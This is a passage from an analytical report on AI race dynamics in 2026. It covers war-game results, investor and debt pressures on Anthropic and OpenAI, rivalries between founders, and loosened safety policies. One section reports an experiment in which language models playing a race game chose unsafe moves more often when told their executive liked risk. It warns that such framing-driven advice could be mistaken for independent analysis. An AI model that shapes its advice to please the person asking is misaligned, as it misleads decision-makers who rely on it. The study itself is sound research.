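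The company teams generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it in their own research. In only a few games did the players agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and at least one party with substantial research capacity usually chose to defect. Defecting was harder if the players had put more work into verification, but they rarely made audits a priority.

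In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay for safety, and no team took it. Many of these players knew the field and worried about AI risk in real life, so concern was evidently not enough to make them wait when they were playing a company in a race.

But the game itself pushed them in that direction. Teams had victory conditions. Because no turns followed the last one, a company in that turn could not benefit from waiting or be punished for cheating. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Privately asking a team whether it wants to defect may also suggest the idea.

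The evidence is also informal. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the results, largely from memory. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report that defections were "common" without counting them. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk. Because the games also included two governments, it is hard to say what the companies would have done by themselves. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, such as a secret project behind a public treaty, but not for estimating how often agreements would fail.

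### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the two-player race that people had played, under the same rules. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
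| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

Play varied far more from person to person than most models' play did from race to race. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns of play, which covered 87% of the players' races. People used all 11, while three cautious patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races. Almost every race by the two Claude models followed one of two patterns, both of which began with two safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the common patterns.

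The best predictor of a player's next move also varied between models. For people and Claude Sonnet 5 it was the rival's last move, for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely in nearly every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high, which matches the theory much more closely than people's behavior did.

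Instructions could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious, and others that the executive liked risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious. The human players' own taste for risk, measured by their choice of a gamble, made almost no difference to how often they played unsafely.

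The descriptions mattered just as much when Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four or five companies. With no description, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it was unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. These results do not prove that leading made the model take more risks, because a model that has already taken more risks is more likely to be in the lead.

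It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters, the model's choices could depend on which letter stood for which word, even though the game was the same.

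These results are weak evidence of what a company would do, since people still decide whether it keeps an agreement. The results matter more if those people ask a model for advice. An executive who describes the company as bold might get a bold recommendation and mistake it for an independent analysis. Two rivals that consulted different models could get opposite answers to the same question, and neither would have reason to expect it. The experiment tested models as players, not advisers, and included none of the leading models of December 2026, so the size of this problem is uncertain. A company could easily check for it by asking the same question in several ways.

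### From players to companies

The most obvious difference between the experiment and a real race is the stakes. Players could win only £2, so they had little reason to work out what a 90% maximum risk meant, and a board facing a 90% chance of ruin would surely consider it more carefully. But a board won't know the exact risk of each choice, as the online players did, and even they paid more attention to their rivals than to the risk. Developers, whose estimates of the danger differ several-fold, may have even more reason to base their choices on what their rivals do.

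A company also reacts more slowly than a person. One player can respond to an unsafe move within two minutes, whereas a company must notice the move, debate a response, and reassign staff and computing power. Its directors can overrule the chief executive, and its employees can object, resign or talk to the press. These delays and checks should make impulsive retaliation rarer, but they could also make a race harder to stop, because the same people have to agree to slow down again. None of the experiments tested an organisation like this. The closest were the role-play teams, which had two or three members and played for an afternoon.

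Companies can also talk, put terms in writing and invite inspectors. Players in the online race and the repeated dilemmas could do none of these, so their failure to cooperate is weaker evidence about how companies would behave than it seems. The role-play teams could negotiate and still cheated, but their rules rewarded winning.

The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to AI developers. The direction of the effects in the repeated dilemmas is more likely to, because many researchers found it with different payoffs and different people. It suggests that developers drafting an agreement should consider how much an honest member would lose before discovering a breach, as well as how much a cheat would gain. If members renewed a pause each month after an inspector's report, each would risk being cheated for roughly one month, whereas a one-year pause without inspection could expose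 them to a full year of cheating.

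## How do investors and spending commitments affect restraint?

The head of a frontier developer answers to people who bought shares, lent money or signed long contracts because they expected the company to grow very fast. A pause would disappoint them even if every rival paused too. The players in the online race had £2 at stake and did not have to answer to anyone.

### Money raised on growth

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, following a profit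 of $974 million, though the loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable gifts.

In November, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. It expected to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a concurrent private one, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers at that price are paying mostly for future growth, much of which would have to come from models Anthropic has not yet built.

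Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares to somebody else, but they can't ask the company for their money back. Selling lowers the share price without reducing the company's cash. The lower price matters when the company next needs money. To raise $20 billion, it must sell a 2% stake if investors value it at $1 trillion, but a 4% stake if they value it at $500 billion.

OpenAI is closer to needing that money. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted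 operating loss, which leaves out some costs, of $10.9 billion. OpenAI has also struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. The company says its advertising business is growing rapidly and it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity.

Investors had become more nervous about the whole industry by then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Such a broad fall could slow every developer at once by making computing power harder to finance, but it also gives each of them a stronger reason to impress investors with its next model.

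Employees have a stake too, because developers pay them partly in shares. Someone with $5 million of Anthropic stock would lose $500,000 if a pause lowered the price by 10%. Many of the people who would have to carry out a pause would therefore lose money from it. The incentive to resist a pause is weaker for Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

### Contracts that outlast a pause

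Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion alone equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can't pay it comfortably unless it keeps growing.

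Some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use quickly. The company also disclosed that if it misses certain payments, other creditors may be able to demand their money early, and it could lose access to computing power (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Fixed spending commitments make it harder for a company to pause, because pausing saves very little money and a long pause could leave the company unable to pay. The commitments are not in themselves a reason to race. If Anthropic owes $70 billion next year whether it pauses or not, it should ignore that sum when it compares the two choices, as long as it can pay. Rivals can also see the commitments in a company's filing, and a company with $895 billion of them will have trouble persuading rivals that it would stay paused for two years.

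Some suppliers are now shareholders. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Broadcom therefore gains in several ways if Anthropic keeps buying. Google, which is both a supplier and a rival developer, bought about $10 billion of shares. As a part-owner, Google bears some of the loss when it takes business from Anthropic, which should make it slightly less eager to break an agreement between them. But Google's new shares are under 1% of the company, so this purchase alone changes little.

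### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue postpones its next model by three months. The example rests on four assumptions.

- Revenue starts at $17 billion a quarter.
- Without the delay, it would grow by 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over the next four quarters, continuing the recent slowdown.
- All growth depends on new models, so revenue stays flat for one quarter and then follows the same path, three months late.
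- If the company delays alone, it also loses 10% of its sales to rivals for the whole year.

The company would take in $133 billion over the year without the delay, $109 billion if it and all its rivals delayed, and $98 billion if it delayed alone. The table shows the lost revenue at this growth rate and two others.

| Growth without the delay | Loss if everyone delays | Loss if the company delays alone |
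|---|---|---|
| **10% every quarter** | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| **40%, 30%, 20%, then 10%** | $24 billion | $35 billion |
| **47% every quarter** | $62 billion | $76 billion |

In the middle row, an agreement saves the company the $11 billion of sales it would otherwise lose to rivals, but the company still loses $24 billion by waiting. A company growing this fast would find a delay expensive even if it had no competitors, though developers often blame their haste on competition.

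OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn offers some support for the assumption that growth depends on new models. Insiders blamed it on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to Landymore and to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. But OpenAI's customers could turn to a better model from Anthropic. If no company had released a better model, they might have kept increasing their spending on the models they already had. If that extra spending made up half the shortfall, the loss from a joint delay would fall from $24 billion to $12 billion. The calculation also ignores costs, which would fall somewhat if the company served fewer customers.

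Anthropic could afford any of the losses in the first two rows. At the end of September, before the share sales, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But its investors might still mind a great deal. If they require a return of 10% a year, a three-month delay in all of Anthropic's future profits would lower its value by about 2.4%, or $35 billion. If they require 30%, the delay would lower it by about $95 billion.

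Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The model would include the computing bills that continue during the delay, the promises to customers and the effect on executives' pay. A company that had already set aside money for a delay could more easily keep a promise to pause, and rivals would have more reason to believe that promise.

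### A shorter horizon

A company that fears it will run out of money has less reason to care about profits five years away. If its chance of failing is 20% each year, its chance of surviving that long is only one in three. In a model, this works like a higher discount rate. A firm that already discounted the future by 30% a year would now discount it by about 50%. Impatience can make two firms that were pacing themselves start to race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example with rising danger.

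Debt can make the owners of a struggling company reckless. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and will be worth $90 billion if it proceeds carefully. All of that would go to its lenders, leaving nothing for the shareholders. If it rushes out a risky model instead, it has an even chance of being worth $150 billion or nothing. Its average value falls to $75 billion, but the shareholders can now expect $25 billion. The lenders can expect only $50 billion, so they would want the company to be careful. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to be close to owing more than it is worth, but the example suggests that an agreement signed while its members are rich may fail when one of them gets into financial trouble.

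Anthropic can be more patient after its share sale. But it is likely to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

### What directors may do

The law gives directors considerable freedom to slow down, though people sometimes claim it obliges them to maximise profit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts seldom overrule directors who informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision and acted in good faith. The board of an ordinary company can postpone a product because an accident would damage the business. It has less freedom when a buyer offers to take over the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors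 could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). This duty lets directors give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough holding can sue if directors fail to strike a balance, but members of the public can't, though they would suffer most from a disaster. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the structure might make some investors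 pay less for the shares. If so, the lower price has already compensated those investors for some restraint.

Anthropic's main addition to this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees hold a single special share with no financial value, so they don't profit when the company does. According to Ortutay, they elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the agreement of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis notes that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

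The trust could therefore make trouble for managers who raced too hard, but could not easily order a pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Outside shareholders have even less power. Sharma explains that to sue to enforce the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares.

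Anthropic's investors can sell their shares and complain, but they cannot vote the founders out for pausing AI development. This makes it harder for the founders to blame shareholders for a decision not to pause. The same is true at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But at the time of the reorganisation, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation's wealth is also largely in OpenAI shares, so a long pause would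 reduce the money it has to give away.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had more direct power than Anthropic's trust has now. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, it owed investors no duty to make a profit, and it could dismiss the chief executive itself. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most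 of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to act, but they could not make employees stay. If they had held out, they might have controlled a company with no staff while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft. A board that imposed an unpopular pause would face the same threat, especially if a rival outside the agreement was hiring.

However, the crisis did not test a pause. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the crisis, found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision badly, so employees had little reason to side with them. A board that stopped a dangerous project and published its evidence might win more support, particularly now that more than a thousand employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Unhappy researchers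 would also have fewer places to go if a pause covered every developer.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might put safety before sales. According to Sharma, the company wrote in its filing that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, based on case-by-case assessments. Such warnings make restraint legally safer, since shareholders who were told about possible delays would struggle to argue that the company had misled them.

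Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. An agreement that restricted automated research would therefore restrict what investors have paid for. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict, warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures.

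Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could hurt its business by provoking "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the long list of dangers covers little of the risk to everybody else. Securities law calls for this focus on investors, but it makes a prospectus a poor place to learn how much a company would sacrifice for the public.

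The timing of Anthropic's public offering can be interpreted in two ways. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the company proposed a conditional slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Karpf argues that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Yet announcing a willingness to slow down just before asking investors for money carries some risk of putting them off. The promise also committed Anthropic to little, since it depended on rivals who had agreed to nothing.

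An agreement could be slightly easier to check if the developers are listed companies. Anthropic now has to publish its finances every quarter, and a large rise in research spending during a pause would look suspicious. Lying to investors is also illegal, so if a developer claimed to be keeping to a pacing agreement while secretly racing, its shareholders could sue and regulators could prosecute, even though no court would enforce the agreement itself.

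### Investors who would gain from caution

A serious accident would hurt shareholders too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers as possible consequences. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

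Investors who own shares in many companies across the economy have more reason to be careful than the owners of a single developer. In the earlier example with five developers, each could gain $100 million by adding $500 million of expected damage. A pension fund with an equal share of every company would lose money if more than a fifth of that damage fell on companies it owned. It would also gain nothing when one developer took customers from another.

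Such funds may still oppose a pause. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown could immediately cost the funds a lot in return for protection against a disaster that may never come. Funds that did want a pause could press several developers at once, but the founders' votes would limit what they could achieve at Anthropic or Meta.

Google can pay for a delay with profits from search and advertising, and Meta with profits from its social networks. OpenAI has no comparable source of income. A joint pause would therefore hurt some developers much more than others. An agreement might have to allow for that, for example by letting all of them keep selling existing models.

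A pause might even save money. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than its long-term supply. If the company trained fewer models for three months, it could use the long-term supply to serve customers and let some of the short-term contracts lapse.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that companies should pace themselves for business reasons. A company that would save more than it lost by slowing down can do so alone, without an agreement. But a company with Anthropic's recent growth is unlikely to save that much. In the middle row of the table, a joint delay costs it $24 billion of revenue, more than its entire operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter. Sacks's argument is more plausible for a company growing by 10% a quarter, which would lose about $8 billion.

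## Do feuds between the leaders of AI companies matter?

Any chief executive who had raised money on a promise of growth would find a pause expensive. But the people who run the American developers also have a history with one another. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after his own break with OpenAI. If these people distrust each other more than strangers would, an agreement among their companies may fail even where the incentives would allow it.

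### Fear of DeepMind

In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, the AI laboratory Hassabis had co-founded. On 25 May that year, Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

On the day OpenAI opened that December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counter-offer "to try to kill it". The next day, OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Two months later, Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, to pay newcomers whatever it took. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

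Hassabis wrote none of these emails, and Musk offers almost no evidence for the charge in them. When readers of the archive asked what the charge was based on, one guessed that the founders were really worried about Google. Another pointed out that Hassabis was a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards players for betraying their allies at the right moment.

### Musk against OpenAI

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that a non-profit was still the right structure for OpenAI. They began to design a company, in which Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control, though he said his control would "change quickly". In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but warned that his plan would let him become a dictator himself. In the same email, they praised Altman's past answers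 to them but told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. He left the board in February 2018, convinced that only Tesla, his car company, could hope to rival Google.

Musk says that he put $38 million into a charity and that Altman and Brockman secretly turned it into a moneymaking business, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a court filing that he had pledged $1 billion. Its lawyers argued that his gifts came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

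The emails make it hard to believe that Musk knew nothing. Altman sent him a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new business. But his sense of grievance predates the lawsuit. In October 2022 he called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad".

The quarrel became one between competitors when Musk founded xAI in 2023. In August 2025 a judge let OpenAI pursue a claim that Musk had made a sham $97.3 billion bid to disrupt its fundraising (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). OpenAI also called Musk's lawsuit a tactic to slow a rival, which he denied (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*).

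Musk lost that case on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial. The jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so they never decided whether his accusations were true. Musk said he would appeal.

In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through engineers who had changed jobs. A judge dismissed the suit in June because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI appealed in July (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The day MLex reported the appeal, Fortune's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered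 the two men's latest exchange.

### Altman and Amodei

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020. To Vima republished a Wall Street Journal account of those years, which draws on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and with people close to the companies' leaders.

One early quarrel began in 2017, when an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

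After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire him if he did the job badly. Amodei thought this conflicted with the promise.

Altman and Brockman had complaints too. Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board criticism of him. They denied it. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way. He also came to believe that Amodei wanted to keep the public uninformed about AI, after Amodei argued in a conversation for telling the government first. Other disputes were about who could work on the language models and who got the credit for them.

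By the end, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. He and his co-founders have said they left over safety. Safety was evidently one reason, but so were power and recognition.

The quarrel became public in 2026. In February, Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting ads in its chatbot. Later that month, when the Indian prime minister asked technology executives on a stage in New Delhi to join hands, Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead. Anthropic then clashed with the Pentagon over the use of AI in war, and Altman announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the Pentagon. In an internal post, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" and described "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman".

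### What distrust can do to an agreement

The clearest effect of distrust has been the founding of new companies. In his first email to Musk, Altman proposed a new laboratory because Google might otherwise develop AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, whose leaders they no longer trusted. The evidence that distrust led to xAI is weaker. Musk founded it after accusing OpenAI of a bait and switch, but he had already wanted to build AI at Tesla in 2018 to keep up with Google.

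Each new company has made a general agreement harder, because every firm must trust one more rival. Still, AI has made so much money that other people would probably have founded competitors anyway. OpenAI's founders would reply that they were trying to prevent a single company from controlling AGI, a danger that more competitors may reduce.

A leader who despises a rival may also take more risks to beat it, as hostile teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be close to a disaster, and his emails show that this led him to spend more on salaries. They do not show OpenAI cutting safety work to catch up, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote to him, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

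Distrust should also make a company less confident that a rival will keep a promise. A feud can raise the confidence the company needs before it will pause, by making defeat seem worse. In the earlier assurance game, a worse defeat raised the minimum confidence needed from 44% to 62%, so a firm that was 60% confident would no longer pause.

There is little direct evidence that feuds make AI leaders doubt each other's commitment to a pacing agreement, because the rivals have not yet had one. The closest evidence is Amodei's experience of Altman's promises in 2018. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he was confident of working things out with Hassabis, but he offered no such assurance about Altman.

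OpenAI's 2018 charter shows how personal opinion could affect a formal commitment. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Somebody at OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival's values were good enough. If the rival were Anthropic, that person's feelings about the 2020 split, when Anthropic's founders began leaving OpenAI, might well influence the decision.

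### Reading the worst into an ambiguous act

Suppose that each quarter, a rival that is keeping an agreement has a 5% chance of appearing to breach it, while a rival that is cheating has a 50% chance. After one apparent breach, a firm that was 90% sure its rival was keeping the agreement should still be 47% sure, while a firm that was only 60% sure should now be 13% sure. If a firm needs to be at least 44% sure to keep pausing, the first firm keeps pausing and the second starts to race, although both have seen the same thing.

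Hassabis had helped create the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had done so "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman saw an attempt at cooperation as a competitive move, but he still suggested the partnership's head for OpenAI's board.

OpenAI's decision to take a Pentagon contract was also open to interpretation. A company may accept terms that a competitor rejects, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no agreement about military customers. But Amodei saw the decision as part of a pattern he thought he recognized.

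### A rumour about a mathematics problem

In September 2026, a rumour started a short race. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several companies' AI models to study the equations of fluid flow. They considered it a personal project. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The researchers set their newest internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems.

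According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved the problem within 88 hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)). Altman confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted the attempt. The rumours were wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

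Buckmaster, in turn, was suspicious of OpenAI. He had put the pair's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, and he wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had learned from them. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before the pair released it, and said the two sides' proofs differed significantly. At first it said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine also quotes a firmer denial from OpenAI, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system.

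Nobody has produced evidence against the denial, but outsiders cannot confirm it either. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* suggests it would help to know which products the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck says he never tried to deny Alpöge credit for his own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster should lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof when he remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. Bubeck apologised for a separate remark about Buckmaster's career, which Buckmaster had taken as a threat. Bubeck felt that he was negotiating indirectly with Anthropic, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had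 used its internal models and Alpöge would not join the calls.

Altman described the motive for the effort as curiosity, and OpenAI might have reacted the same way to a rumour about a company it liked, so the dispute is better evidence of the effects of secrecy than of personal dislike. It is still a bad sign for a pause, because a developer that heard a false rumour of cheating could put thousands of agents to work within days, and it would keep whatever they discovered after the rumour turned out to be wrong. Evaluators with access to both companies' logs might have settled the question about Codex quickly, whatever the two sides thought of each other.

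### Would friends do any better?

Personal trust can decide the outcome only in an assurance game, or when repeated dealings have turned a prisoner's dilemma into one. Otherwise the leaders' feelings hardly matter, because even old friends would face the same investors, spending commitments and Chinese competitors.

The feuds may be as much a result of the race as a cause of it. OpenAI's founders began as allies and fell out when they had to decide who would control something they thought might rule the world. Brockman was also a friend of Daniela Amodei's before he recruited her. Replacing today's leaders with people who got on well might not help for long if the new leaders had to divide the same power.

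The feuds also haven't stopped the leaders from agreeing in public. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed this within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman also said that OpenAI would copy Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the remaining obstacles, but does not mention the feuds.

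This is good evidence that enemies can want the same thing, but much weaker evidence that they would rely on each other to deliver it, since none of the four had to stop doing anything in reliance on another's promise. Days later, SpaceXAI was still pursuing antitrust claims against OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone, even after settling with Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*).

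People below the chief executives have many personal ties across companies. Schulman and Sutskever helped start OpenAI and now work at other companies, and both signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside people from several rivals. A researcher who has worked at two developers can tell the second whether people at the first take their safety promises seriously, which is useful when the leaders distrust each other.

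But ties of this kind did not hold OpenAI together. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on its board while her brother Dario's relationship with Altman deteriorated. When engineers moved from xAI to OpenAI, xAI suspected them of taking its secrets with them. Former employees may know whether a company is secretly breaking a pause, but they also know its legitimate trade secrets, and a company that fears losing those secrets will try to keep them quiet about both. An agreement could address this by letting staff report suspected breaches to an evaluator instead of to their new employer.

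## When have developers loosened their safety promises, and when have they held back?

The leading developers have never had a pacing agreement. But several have published rules about when they would stop or add safeguards, and some have since rewritten those rules. In 2026, three companies also held back a model or stopped training, even though this put them at some disadvantage. These decisions are the nearest thing to a test of the theory on real companies.

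### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress got ahead of its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But under a footnote that had been in the policy since October 2024, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or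 was about to, without equivalent measures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, depends much more on what rivals do than earlier versions did. It separates what the company plans to do in any case from a more demanding list of measures that the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

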